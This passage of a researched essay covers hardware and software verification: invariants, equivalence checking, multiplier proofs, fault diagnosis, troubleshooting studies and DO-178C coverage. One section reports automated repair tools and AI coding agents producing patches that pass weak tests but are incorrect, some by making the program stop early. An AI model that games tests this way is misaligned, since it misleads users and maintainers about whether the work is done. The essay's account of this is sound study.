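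In two of the five cases, the engineers had not finished the relevant proofs in time, and in the other three the specification was wrong, so none came from a mistake in the proof method. In one case, the design and the formal specification had both inherited a wrong rule about a status flag from an earlier project. In another, the execution cluster correctly followed its protocol for communicating with the memory cluster, but the protocol gave the wrong result.

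The proofs also assume things about the signals that arrive from the rest of the chip. Kaivola and colleagues checked every such assumption during ordinary simulation of the full chip and found many that needed correcting. The team still relied on testing to check these assumptions, even though proofs had replaced it inside one part of the chip.

### Invariants and how programs find them

Symbolic simulation works best when data passes through a circuit once. Control circuits feed their results back into themselves, possibly for billions of cycles, so proofs about them usually need an invariant.

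A 3-bit counter holds the numbers 0 to 7 and wraps round to 0 after 7. If it starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, it runs through 0, 2, 4, 6 and back to 0, so it never equals 7. The obvious way to prove this is to show that the claim holds at the start and that every step preserves it. The claim holds at the start, but the second part of the proof fails because it must cover every value the claim permits. That includes 5, which would be followed by 7, even though the counter never reaches 5.

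The stronger claim "the counter is always even" is easy to prove. Zero is even, and adding 2 keeps an even number even, including when 6 wraps round to 0. Since 7 is odd, the counter never reaches it. The engineer needed one extra fact about the internal state, at level 3, but didn't need to know what the counter was for.

A more useful invariant of the Pentium's divider is that the remainder always lies between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor. At each step the circuit subtracts the chosen digit times the divisor, then multiplies the result by four. If the remainder is 2.5 times the divisor and the table supplies 2, the next remainder is 4 × 0.5 = 2 times the divisor, which is within the limits. If the table supplies 0, the next remainder is ten times the divisor, and later digits can't correct the error. An engineer can check each table entry separately by confirming that every remainder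 that can select it leads to a next remainder within the limits. This takes at most 2,048 small calculations, which together cover the choice of digit in every possible division. The calculations have to allow for the shortened addition, the detail that Intel got wrong.

On the Core i7, people had to find the invariants. The invariant for the execution cluster's control logic had about 800 components, many of them needed because the chip saves power by stopping the clock in idle parts. Kaivola and colleagues called finding hardware invariants "something of a black art".

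IC3, an algorithm that Aaron Bradley published in 2011, finds invariants automatically. It uses a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or shows that none exist. For the counter, the solver finds that 5, which is 101 in binary, leads to 7. IC3 tries to show that the counter can't reach 101, and then tries to exclude more states at once by ignoring some of the digits. If it ignores the first two, the group includes every state that ends in 1. The counter starts at 000, and adding 2 never changes the last digit, so it can't reach any state in the group. This gives the invariant that the last digit is never 1, which means the counter is always even.

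IC3 may collect thousands of such facts on a real circuit. It first shows that each fact holds for a limited number of steps, and keeps adding facts until it finds a set that every further step preserves and that rules out the failure. A separate program can check this set, called an invariant, without repeating the search. The engineer can read it too, but may not learn much from thousands of facts about individual bits.

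### Proving that two circuits are equal

Synthesis tools can have bugs, so engineers check that the netlist still does what the register-transfer code describes. Wong and colleagues say that engineers repeat this equivalence check after every major change to the gates. Engineers can do the check directly by connecting both circuits to the same inputs and using a SAT solver to search for an input on which their outputs differ. For large circuits, this search is often too hard to do all at once.

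Equivalence checkers break the comparison of two circuits into smaller proofs by pairing up points inside them. They usually match the registers first, often by name, so that only the logic between registers remains to be compared. They then run both circuits on the same random inputs and note which internal signals always agree. Agreement suggests that two signals are equal, and a SAT solver tries to prove it. The checker starts near the inputs and treats signals it has proved equal as a single wire, which makes later proofs easier.

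Suppose two 64-bit adders compute their carries differently. At each position, both take digits a and b and an incoming carry c. The first adder produces a new carry when a and b are both 1, or when c is 1 and exactly one of a and b is 1. The second uses the same rule with "at least one" instead of "exactly one". Some internal signals differ, but checking the eight possible combinations of a, b and c shows that the new carries always agree. Once the checker has proved that the carries from one position are equal, it can use this to prove that the next pair are equal. The carries take 64 × 8 = 512 cases in total, whereas checking every pair of inputs to the adders would take 2¹²⁸.

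This works because synthesis tools tend to leave many internal signals recognisable. The checker uses the wiring, at level 2, and finds the equalities, which are level 3 facts, by itself, so nobody has to know why either adder works.

### Multipliers

Multipliers often lack such matching points. A 64-bit multiplier forms 4,096 one-digit products and adds them up, as in long multiplication, and designers can arrange those additions in many ways. Two correct multipliers may agree at the inputs and outputs but almost nowhere in between, and general SAT solvers then stall. Most SAT solvers rely on a form of reasoning called resolution. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) establishes a theoretical limit on resolution for the identity (xy)z = x(yz), though that is a different problem from checking a single multiplier.

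A program can use algebra to verify a circuit that multiplies two numbers. Since every signal is 0 or 1, an AND gate with inputs x and y computes the product xy, and a NOT gate computes 1 − x. The program can therefore write the whole circuit as equations. It then takes the output number minus the product of the two input numbers, which should equal zero, and replaces each signal with its equation, working back from the outputs to the inputs. If everything cancels, the circuit multiplies correctly.

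The trouble is that the expressions can grow enormously before they cancel. Consider a full adder, the kind of cell that makes up the 8-bit adder, with inputs x, y and z, sum digit s and carry c:

s = x + y + z − 2xy − 2xz − 2yz + 4xyz

c = xy + xz + yz − 2xyz

The expressions for the carry c and the sum s are both complicated, but all their products cancel in 2c + s, leaving x + y + z. A program that recognises the gates as an adder can use the equation 2c + s = x + y + z directly. A program that replaces the gates without keeping the sum and the carry together has to handle all the products, and their number can grow from one layer of the circuit to the next.

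Fast multipliers usually finish with an adder that works out many carries in parallel. This adder has no simple chain of full adders to recognise, and the algebraic expressions become unmanageable. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026) describes two solutions. AMulet2, a tool by Daniela Kaufmann and Armin Biere, finds the fast adder, replaces it with a simple chain, and uses a SAT solver to prove that the two are equivalent. It then verifies the simplified multiplier by algebra. TalisMan2 keeps the original circuit. It guesses short equations between signals, like the one for the full adder, and proves each guess with a SAT solver before relying on it. Mertcan Temel's tool VeSCmul rewrites the circuit in terms of its adders' sums and carries.

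Kaufmann and Saccomani tested both methods on a standard set of 192 multiplier designs with 64-bit inputs, and proved all of them correct. Each of TalisMan2's proofs used between 62 and 16,997 guessed equations. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, took less than seven minutes to check each result, not including the time spent finding the proof.

The tools succeed because their authors know how people build multipliers. The solvers in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) use similar knowledge for a different problem. They are given a formula that describes a multiplier and a fixed output, and must find inputs that produce that output. They recognise the multiplier in the formula, read off the output, and factor that number by standard methods. They check the factors against the original formula before reporting an answer, so a mistake in recognising the circuit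 can leave them without an answer but can't lead them to report a false one.

### Testing each manufactured chip

A correctly designed chip may still not work, since a speck of dust in the factory can break a wire. Engineers commonly model such defects as stuck-at faults, in which one wire is permanently 0 or permanently 1. A circuit with a million wires has two million such possible faults, and a program can use the netlist to search for inputs that expose each one. A single input often exposes many faults. This search requires knowledge of the circuit's parts and connections (level 2), but not its purpose. The model is a simplification, because wires can also touch each other or carry signals too slowly, so factories run other tests as well.

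To expose a wire stuck at 0, a tester must choose inputs that should set the wire to 1. The wire's controllability is how easily the tester can do this. The tester must also make the wrong value change something the test equipment can read, and the wire's observability is how easily the tester can do that. Registers make both tasks harder. For example, a 32-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 1 at each tick takes more than two billion ticks to set its top digit to 1.

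Designers solve this by adding a scan chain, circuitry that in test mode connects the chip's registers in a line, so that each passes its value to the next at every tick. A tester can check the counter in 65 ticks, using 32 to shift in a 0 followed by 31 ones, one to let the counter run normally, and 32 to shift out the result. Scan chains also remove the difficulty that Moore identified in machines with memory. When a tester can set and read every register, the machine has no hidden states, and the tester can treat the logic between the registers as a circuit without memory.

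The Pentium had such circuitry too. Shirriff found that Intel had put switches and shift registers next to the division table to test it. But a factory test compares each chip with its design, and the five wrong entries were in the design. A Pentium with those entries could therefore have every transistor in its intended place and pass.

### How often the first version works

After all these checks, most chips still need changes once engineers have tried the first samples. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports a survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group in which only 5% of respondents who worked on custom chips said their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. That 5% is about 16 of 320 respondents, and Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) notes that many participants worked on processors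 and AI accelerators, which are among the most complex chips. Figures from before 2024 are not directly comparable, because the survey changed how it recruited people.

The survey doesn't establish why the figure fell. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* suggests that more of the risk now comes from interactions between hardware and software. A product can fail when its parts run together, even if each block is correct and every coverage goal is met. This explanation fits the Core i7 bug, in which one part of the chip correctly followed a faulty protocol, but the evidence for it is a correlation between trends.

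Verification takes about half of project time in the 2026 survey, and much of that goes on debugging, or finding the causes of failures. Siemens' *Part 8* reports that verification engineers in the 2022 edition spent more time on debugging than on any other task. *ML For Hardware Design Interpretability* (Baartmans, Ensinger and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier figure of 44% of verification time for debugging, compared with 21% for running simulations. Debugging is also one of the main uses of AI in the field. According to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey used AI beyond trial projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly into their verification work.

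## How much must people know to find and fix a fault?

Some of the most useful ways to find a fault require almost no knowledge of the artefact's internals. For example, a technician can swap one circuit board in a faulty machine for a working one. If the machine recovers, the old board was at fault. The technician has to know where each board begins and ends, but not what it does.

Swapping parts one at a time can fail when two are broken. In an old-fashioned string of Christmas lights, wired in series, one dead bulb puts out all the others. Someone can find a single dead bulb by trying a good bulb in each socket in turn and putting the old bulb back each time. If two bulbs are dead, the string stays dark throughout this test.

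Software engineers can search through versions of a program in a similar way. If version 1 worked and version 1,000 fails, they test version 500, then the middle version of whichever half contains the switch from working to failing, and so on. This method, called bisection, needs at most ten tests here, because ten halvings are enough to search 1,024 possibilities. It assumes that once the failure appears, every later version has it. The change it finds may not be a mistake, since a harmless change can expose a fault that was already there.

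### Delta debugging

Bisection looks for a single point in a sequence. Delta debugging, developed by the computer scientist Andreas Zeller, also works when a failure depends on a combination of items. Suppose a program crashes on a list of eight commands because the list contains both the third and the sixth. Neither half of the list causes the crash alone, so the algorithm cuts the list into quarters and tries leaving out one quarter at a time. The program still crashes without commands 1 and 2, so the algorithm discards them, and it then discards 7 and 8 for the same reason. Next it tries leaving out single commands, until only 3 and 6 remain. It stops when removing any one of the remaining items makes the failure disappear.

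In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002), Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt applied this to a crash in the Mozilla web browser. The crash had followed 95 user actions, of which three mattered. One line of the 896-line page that Mozilla was printing was enough to cause the crash. The whole search took 139 test runs and 35 minutes. The algorithm used no knowledge of browsers, but it needed a test oracle that could detect the crash automatically.

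Zeller had earlier used delta debugging on changes to code, in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (1999). A graphical program that relied on the debugger GDB did not work properly with a new version of GDB. The two versions of GDB differed in 178,000 lines, and within a few hours the algorithm found the one change responsible. GDB's developers had reworded a message, replacing "arguments" with "argument list", and the graphical program no longer recognised it. An engineer could fix this by restoring the old message or by changing the graphical program to recognise the new one. Choosing between these fixes requires knowing what each program's developers had promised the other's, which further searching would not reveal.

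### Diagnosis from a wiring diagram

An engineer who knows an artefact's parts and connections, at level 2, can narrow down the suspects by reasoning. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, turned this reasoning into a program, the General Diagnostic Engine. Their example is a circuit of three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. The multipliers take five input numbers, A to E, and produce three internal values:

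- M1 computes X = A × C
- M2 computes Y = B × D
- M3 computes Z = C × E

The adders then produce the two outputs:

- A1 computes F = X + Y
- A2 computes G = Y + Z

With A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3, each multiplier should produce 6 and each adder 12. An engineer measures F = 10 and G = 12.

The wrong value of F depends on M1, M2 and A1. If all three worked, F would be 12, so at least one of them is faulty. De Kleer and Williams call such a set of components a conflict.

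The correct value of G also helps, because it leads to a second conflict. If A1 and M1 both work, X is 6 and, since F is 10, Y must be 4. If M3 and A2 work as well, Z is 6 and G should be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so at least one of A1, M1, M3 and A2 is faulty.

Any explanation has to include at least one part from each conflict. There are four minimal explanations, meaning that none contains a smaller one:

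- A1 alone
- M1 alone
- M2 and A2 together
- M2 and M3 together

M2 can't be the only faulty part. A wrong Y of 4 would explain F, but it would also make G wrong unless a fault in A2 or M3 cancelled the error.

These four sets summarise a larger number of possibilities. Five parts, each working or broken, allow 32 combinations. The two measurements rule out only five of these, because parts outside a set might also be broken without affecting the measured outputs. The program tracks the minimal sets to avoid listing every combination, since the number of combinations doubles with each added part.

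To choose the next measurement, the program needs a rough estimate of how often each part fails. If every part has a 1% chance of being broken, independently of the others, then A1 alone and M1 alone are each about a hundred times as likely as either pair. X is the best point to measure. If X is wrong, M1 is faulty. If X is 6, M1 alone can't be the cause, and A1 becomes the most likely one. Measuring Y would be much less useful, because Y should be 6 whether A1 or M1 is faulty. In general, the program picks the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty on average. On a chip, scan chains make such internal measurements practical.

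The engineer doesn't have to know how a multiplier works or how it tends to break. The program uses only a description of what each part does when it works, and treats any departure from that as a fault. But de Kleer and Williams assume that a part behaves the same way every time, which excludes intermittent faults and parts with memory. They also assume that the design is correct and only this copy is broken, so their program, like a factory test, could miss a design error such as the Pentium's.

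### How technicians search

Technicians often reason much less than this. In 1974, Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Danish nuclear research establishment at Risø, and his colleague Jensen analysed 40 records of electronics technicians thinking aloud as they looked for faults. According to Rasmussen's summary in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (1976), technicians in an ordinary workshop took a rapid series of measurements and judged each one good or bad by itself. They used something like a map of the usual signal routes through electronic equipment, with convenient places to measure and the values to expect there.

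When measurements were unpleasant or risky to make, the technicians thought carefully about what the available readings implied about the instrument's structure and function. When measuring was easy, they kept to their familiar routines, even when some thought would have led to a shortcut. An unnecessary measurement may take only a few seconds, so the routine could be a sensible choice as well as a habit.

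If technicians mostly use search routines, lessons in theory may not improve their work much. In *Review and Evaluation of Empirical Research in Troubleshooting* (1985), Morris and Rouse reached this conclusion from experiments in which teaching people the theory behind a system did not by itself make them better at finding its faults. People did better when they were also taught how to use their knowledge of the system, or were given a procedure to follow.

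*Structured Troubleshooting*, a later Dutch evaluation, supports this. It describes a job-focused course that taught beginning technicians a method of diagnosis. Technicians who took it solved twice as many malfunctions as those with traditional training, and in less time. The traditional course could also be a third shorter with no loss in troubleshooting performance. The new course changed both the method and the amount of practical work, so we can't credit the doubling entirely to dropping theory.

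Expert knowledge may be less about internals than one would expect. Kieras (1985), in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment from Written Instructions*, asked people to describe pieces of electronic equipment in front of them. Some were experts with years of experience, many of them former military technicians. The experts talked a good deal about how to operate the equipment and rarely about how it worked inside. This is weak evidence about what they knew, since people in a follow-up study said more about the internals when asked.

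### Learning how a device works

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested directly whether knowledge of internals helps. They taught 40 participants to operate a control panel of switches, buttons and lights, but explained its internals to only half of them. The aim was to make one light flash. One half learned ten operating procedures by rote. The other half first learned that the panel controlled a "phaser bank" on the starship Enterprise, and studied a diagram of how power flowed from a booster to two accumulators, either of which could fire the phasers. Eight of the ten procedures dealt with malfunctions.

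| Measure | Knew the diagram | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct a week later | 78% | 71% |
| Took a possible short cut a week later | 48% | 16% |

The people who knew the diagram saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. But learning the diagram had taken them 1,141 seconds on average, so by the end of training they had spent about six minutes more than the others. Their knowledge helped mainly when they could use it to depart from the instructions. For example, some procedures required participants to go through the whole firing sequence even after a light had shown that it couldn't work, and the people who knew the diagram were much more likely to skip the useless steps.

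Participants who knew the diagram did not always draw the right conclusion from it. In one malfunction, the lights showed that the booster and the main accumulator were working, but the phasers would not fire. The phaser bank had to be broken, so there was no point in trying the other accumulator. About 80% of them tried it anyway, compared with 90% of the other participants. Like the technicians at their benches, they made an easy check when they could have reasoned instead. Kieras and Bovair think participants had merged the procedures into a simple rule of trying one accumulator and then the other.

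In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. The five who knew the diagram took an average of 7.4 actions to find their first procedure, which requires at least seven. Four of the five without it first found a shorter procedure, of five actions, but took an average of 26 to find it. When malfunctions began, people without the diagram used 23.1 actions per problem, against 9.2 for those with it. By their third run through the same malfunctions, those without it used only 8.2. Knowing the internals helped most when problems were new, and practice made up for not knowing them.

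Kieras reports in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that the starship story made no difference. A third experiment, in the version that Kieras and Bovair published in 1984, showed that the useful part of the lesson was how the controls and components connected, not the descriptions of the components or the general principles. Knowledge of connections is level 2, the level the General Diagnostic Engine starts from. A panel with two accumulators is a very simple device, though, and someone redesigning an accumulator will need to know more about it than where it connects.

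### Reading a program before changing it

Programmers who change an unfamiliar program have to decide how much of it to read. Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987), in *Mental models and software maintenance*, analysed videotapes of experienced programmers adding a feature to a personnel database. Some traced the flow of data through the whole program before they changed anything, and their changes worked. Those who read only the parts they thought they needed made changes that failed, because they had not learned how the program's components affected one another.

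But the program was only about 200 lines long, and a programmer can't read a million-line program in the same way. Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, gave a 636-line text formatter to 12 programmers with an average of 7.6 years' experience. Each had to make one change, such as adding boldface or centring the page footers. None read the program systematically. On average they looked at a fifth of its procedures, which contained less than a third of its lines, and nobody looked at more than about half.

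These programmers generally did well. They guessed from names what a procedure was for, and one correctly predicted that a procedure for footers would have a companion for headers. They ignored whatever seemed irrelevant. But they missed some interactions between distant parts of the program, as the unsuccessful readers in the earlier study had. Koenemann and Robertson believe the programmers would have noticed most of these mistakes immediately if they could have run their changes, which the experiment didn't allow.

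A larger test favours reading first, though less decisively. Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas, in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, gave 38 computer science students two changes to make to a library system of 3,600 lines. The students had professional tools and could run the program. Of the 22 who began by getting an overview, 16 completed both changes correctly, compared with 8 of the 16 who started editing straight away. The overview group's median time was longer for the first change (53 minutes against 39) but shorter for the second (59 against 70).

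The groups were so small that chance could account for a difference of that size. The students also chose their own strategies, so the ones who looked before editing may have been more careful in general. And "systematic" meant much less here than in the study of the personnel database. Students qualified if they read documentation or tried out the program before changing it, and they didn't have to trace how data moved through all 3,600 lines. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for getting an overview, at level 2, than for understanding the whole program.

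### Does reading find more faults than testing?

In the comprehension studies, programmers knew what change they had to make. Basili and Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987) compared ways to discover faults that nobody had pointed out. The participants were 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students, who examined four small programs by three methods:

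- In code reading, they worked out what each short piece of code did, combined these descriptions into an account of the whole program, and compared it with the specification.
- In functional testing, a black-box method, they chose inputs from the specification, including values at the edges of each permitted range.
- In structural testing, they used the code to choose inputs that would make every statement run at least once.

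Among the professionals, code reading found the most faults and found them fastest. Functional testing came next, ahead of structural testing, even though only the structural testers could see the code. A faulty statement can give the right answer for the chosen input, so complete statement coverage can miss faults that appear only with other inputs. The readers had to understand the code to apply their method, whereas the structural testers could treat it as a list of statements to execute.

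The best method also depended on the type of fault. Code readers were better at finding mistakes in how parts of a program passed information to each other, while functional testers were better at finding mistakes in the order of its steps. The students' results were less clear. In one group, code reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing, but in another there was no difference among the three. *A comparison of software verification techniques*, from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, also ranks code reading first, at the lowest cost, and structural testing last. Basili and Selby belonged to the same research programme, so its agreement is only weak independent evidence.

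Independent replications produced different results. Wood, Roper and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing and Combining Software Defect Detection Techniques*, found the three methods about equally effective overall. The best method depended on the program and its faults, and using all three together found considerably more faults than using any one alone. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment with students and repeated it eight times at different sites. They found functional and structural testing equally effective and code reading worse. Their structural testers had to exercise every branch in the code, which is a stricter requirement than running every statement.

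Differences between the participants may explain some of this, since code reading depends on skill and the students had less practice than NASA's professionals. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues also found that how well code reading worked varied greatly between programs. The experiments therefore don't establish that reading a program's code is better than testing it from outside, but they do make it hard to defend relying on only one of the two.

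### Do programmers benefit from a list of suspects?

A tool can use coverage to locate a fault as well as to measure testing. Tarantula, a well-known method, scores each line of a program by which tests run it, without any information about what the line is for. If f is the share of failing tests that run the line and p is the share of passing tests that do, the score is f / (f + p). A line that every test runs scores 0.5. If every failing test runs a line but only one in ten passing tests does, the line scores 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91.

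Researchers had usually judged such tools by how high they ranked the faulty line. Parnin and Orso questioned this measure in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011). They asked 34 graduate students to debug a Java version of Tetris and a larger Java program that processes text files, with or without a ranked list from Tarantula. The list helped the more skilled participants fix the fault faster in Tetris, the easier task, but made no clear difference on the harder one.

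Parnin and Orso then changed the lists by hand, moving the faulty line up the list for one program and down the list for the other. Neither change had a significant effect. Participants jumped around the list looking for lines that fitted their own ideas about the cause, whereas the usual way of judging the tools assumed that people would go through it line by line. They did not always recognise the faulty line when they reached it, because a line that is wrong often looks reasonable without its context. Similarly, in the experiments by Shi, Yang and Chen, a correct explanation of a bug's cause helped AI agents more than its correct location did.

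### When deeper knowledge pays

Across these studies, people found familiar faults with a rough idea of how the parts fit together, a good search routine and a quick way to check each guess. Extra knowledge helped when it was specific enough to guide their next step, which general theory rarely was. The results on this point were largely consistent across the experiments on electronics, the control panel and programs. They differed mostly on how much of a program someone should read before changing it.

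New faults are harder to handle because routines come from earlier cases. Rasmussen was concerned with people who run power stations and chemical plants, where the most dangerous conditions may never have occurred before. Reviews of accidents often showed that operators had misidentified the state of the plant in an unfamiliar situation. Rasmussen thought operators tended to stick to procedures that had worked for common problems, such as a faulty instrument. Good performance on familiar faults therefore doesn't show that someone can handle new ones. Even experts can rely too much on familiar patterns. One expert in Kieras's study was confused by a signal generator because its outputs were on the left of the panel, where inputs usually go.

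This evidence comes from observation and accident reports, which can't show that operators who knew more theory would have done better. The control panel experiments give more direct evidence. People who knew how the panel worked had their largest advantage the first time they met a given malfunction, and almost none by the third time.

Methods that examine one part at a time fail when faults interact. Simple examples are the Christmas lights and the circuit with a faulty M2, where a second fault in A2 or M3 can hide M2's error from one of the outputs. To consider such explanations, an engineer needs to know which parts can affect the same result. In software, many interactions come from details that no wiring diagram contains, such as two procedures making different assumptions about the same variable. Programmers need facts at level 3 to find these interactions before a user does.

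Changing a design requires the most knowledge. A technician who replaces a dead component restores a design that somebody has already verified, but a programmer who fixes a bug produces a new one that nobody has checked yet. The programmer must therefore predict what else the change will affect, or have tests good enough to reveal it.

### Repairs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Suppose a function for leap years wrongly returns "true" for 1900. The tests check 1900, 2023 and 2024. A programmer could add a line that returns "false" whenever the year is 1900. The function would then pass every test but still be wrong about 2100. Another programmer might return "false" for every century year, which also passes but gets 2000 wrong. Both programmers found the faulty line and understood the code, but they lacked the part of the specification that makes an exception for years divisible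 by 400.

Programs that write patches automatically are especially prone to this, because many of them use the tests as their only standard. GenProg, an early and influential example, edits a faulty program by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the program. It keeps the variants that do better on the tests and edits them further until one passes them all. It uses the failing tests to decide where to edit, but has no representation of what the program is for. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 out of 105 bugs in large programs, for about $8 each.

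Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They found that GenProg had produced patches that really passed the tests for only 18 of the 105 bugs, and correct patches for two. Much of the difference between 55 and 18 came from weak checks in the test scripts. Some scripts checked only whether the program had finished without reporting an error and ignored its output, so a patch could pass by making the program stop early.

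Most of the patches had the same effect as deleting a feature. Some removed functions that users needed, and some introduced security holes. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

Language models write far better patches than GenProg did, and developers commonly measure them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A patch counts as correct if it passes tests chosen from the project. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied patches from three leading tools and found that 7.8% of them counted as correct but failed the developers' full set of tests, part of which the benchmark doesn't run.

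They then generated new tests to look for differences between each AI patch and the one a human developer had written. Of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the human version. Some of these could still be correct, since a problem may have several solutions. The researchers inspected the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. For many of the others, they couldn't tell from the problem description whether the patch was correct. Altogether, they estimated that the weak tests had raised the tools' reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

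Project maintainers apply a stricter standard than passing the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers review patches by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of their objections concerned code quality rather than what the code did, and they also rejected some of the original human patches. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally do, and newer models may do better.

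GenProg's failures and those of recent models differ greatly in number, but in both cases the tests omitted part of the specification. Wang, Pradel and Liu could detect many of the missing requirements because each problem came with a human solution to compare against. An engineer with a new bug has no such solution and has to get the missing requirements from the program's users, documentation or maintainers.

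## What internal evidence do safety standards demand?

Makers of aircraft software have to convince a regulator, and passing tests is not enough to do that. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American aviation body RTCA issued in December 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) that following the standard is an acceptable way to meet its regulations, though not the only one.

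### Tracing requirements to code

A safety assessment gives each piece of software a level according to the worst result of its failure. The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, set out the coverage rules of the previous edition, DO-178B, which DO-178C kept:

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Requirements that tests must cover | Code that tests must cover |
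|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | High-level and low-level | Every statement and decision, plus MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | High-level and low-level | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | High-level and low-level | Every statement |
| D | Minor | High-level | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

Requirements are the individual items of a specification. A high-level requirement might be to sound a warning if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code. The developer records which code carries out each requirement and which tests check it. The developer also links each piece of code back to a requirement, because code without one might do something nobody asked for.

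Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure which code those tests ran. If some code did not run, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose. Engineers are not supposed to close the gap by reading the code and writing a test to match. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that an engineer who does this tends to assume the code's present behaviour is correct, and that the resulting test can't reveal a requirement the programmer forgot.

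### Four tests for "(A and B) or C"

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's result by itself. A decision is a true-or-false expression in the code, and its conditions are the simple true-or-false parts within it.

Suppose an aircraft raises the panels on its wings that help it slow down after landing if "(A and B) or C" is true. A means that there is weight on the left wheels, B that there is weight on the right wheels, and C that the pilot has used a manual override. Four tests are enough:

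| Test | A | B | C | Result | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true | A and B together are enough without C |
| 2 | false | true | false | false | Only A differs from test 1, so A matters |
| 3 | true | false | false | false | Only B differs from test 1, so B matters |
| 4 | true | false | true | true | Only C differs from test 3, so C matters |

With only eight possible combinations, MC/DC saves few tests here. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions, because a decision with n conditions can need as few as n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. In software from five airborne systems, Hayhurst and colleagues report two decisions with at least 36 conditions. Trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC could need only 37 tests.

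The four tests can still miss a mistake. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)", all four tests pass, and they also satisfy MC/DC for the wrong expression. But the pilot's override no longer works when there is no weight on the left wheels. Test 4 would have exposed the error if it had used the override with A false and B true.

The number of tests MC/DC requires also depends on how the programmer lays out the code. If one line computes "A and B" and stores the answer, and the next combines it with C, tests 1, 2 and 4 satisfy MC/DC for each line separately. A program that ignored B would pass those three tests. Hayhurst and colleagues give a similar example and warn that covering the parts of a decision doesn't always cover the whole decision.

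On the five-level scale, tracing requires level 2 knowledge of the parts and their connections, and a reason for each part. MC/DC adds some level 3 facts, because the developer has to find a situation in which each condition decides the outcome. Neither requires a causal account of why the algorithm works, and neither can show that the requirements are right. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software followed its requirements, which let it act on a single faulty sensor.

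Coverage also provides little evidence about timing, or about two parts of a program interfering with each other's memory. DO-178C deals with these separately by requiring reviews and analyses of the code at levels A to C.

### Does coverage predict fewer faults?

Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. However, about 81% of the decisions in the five airborne systems had a single condition, and for those MC/DC requires only testing both outcomes.

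The best evidence for MC/DC comes from HETE-2, a scientific satellite. Engineers first tested its attitude-control software against the specification, then added tests to reach MC/DC. The added tests found important errors that the first set had missed, though the work took about 40% of total testing time.

Other experiments found that high coverage is a poor guide to how well a set of tests finds faults. In 2014 Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes built 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and measured how many artificial faults each set caught. Sets with higher coverage caught more, but largely because they contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple ones. Matt Staats and colleagues (2012) studied avionics software and found that meeting a coverage target,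 including MC/DC, was by itself a poor sign that tests would find faults. Coverage helped more when they used it to supplement tests generated in another way.

These results are compatible. The HETE-2 engineers used coverage to find gaps in tests they had written from the specification, which is its intended use under DO-178C. Tests automatically generated only to raise coverage can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. None of these experiments measured failures in flight, so they don't show how much MC/DC contributes to airliner safety.

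### Toyota and unintended acceleration

American regulators don't approve a car's software before the car goes on sale. Outside engineers examined Toyota's software only after many drivers had complained of unintended acceleration. In these cars, a computer rather than a cable links the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls how much air reaches the engine. The computer reads the pedal's position and controls how far a motor opens the throttle.

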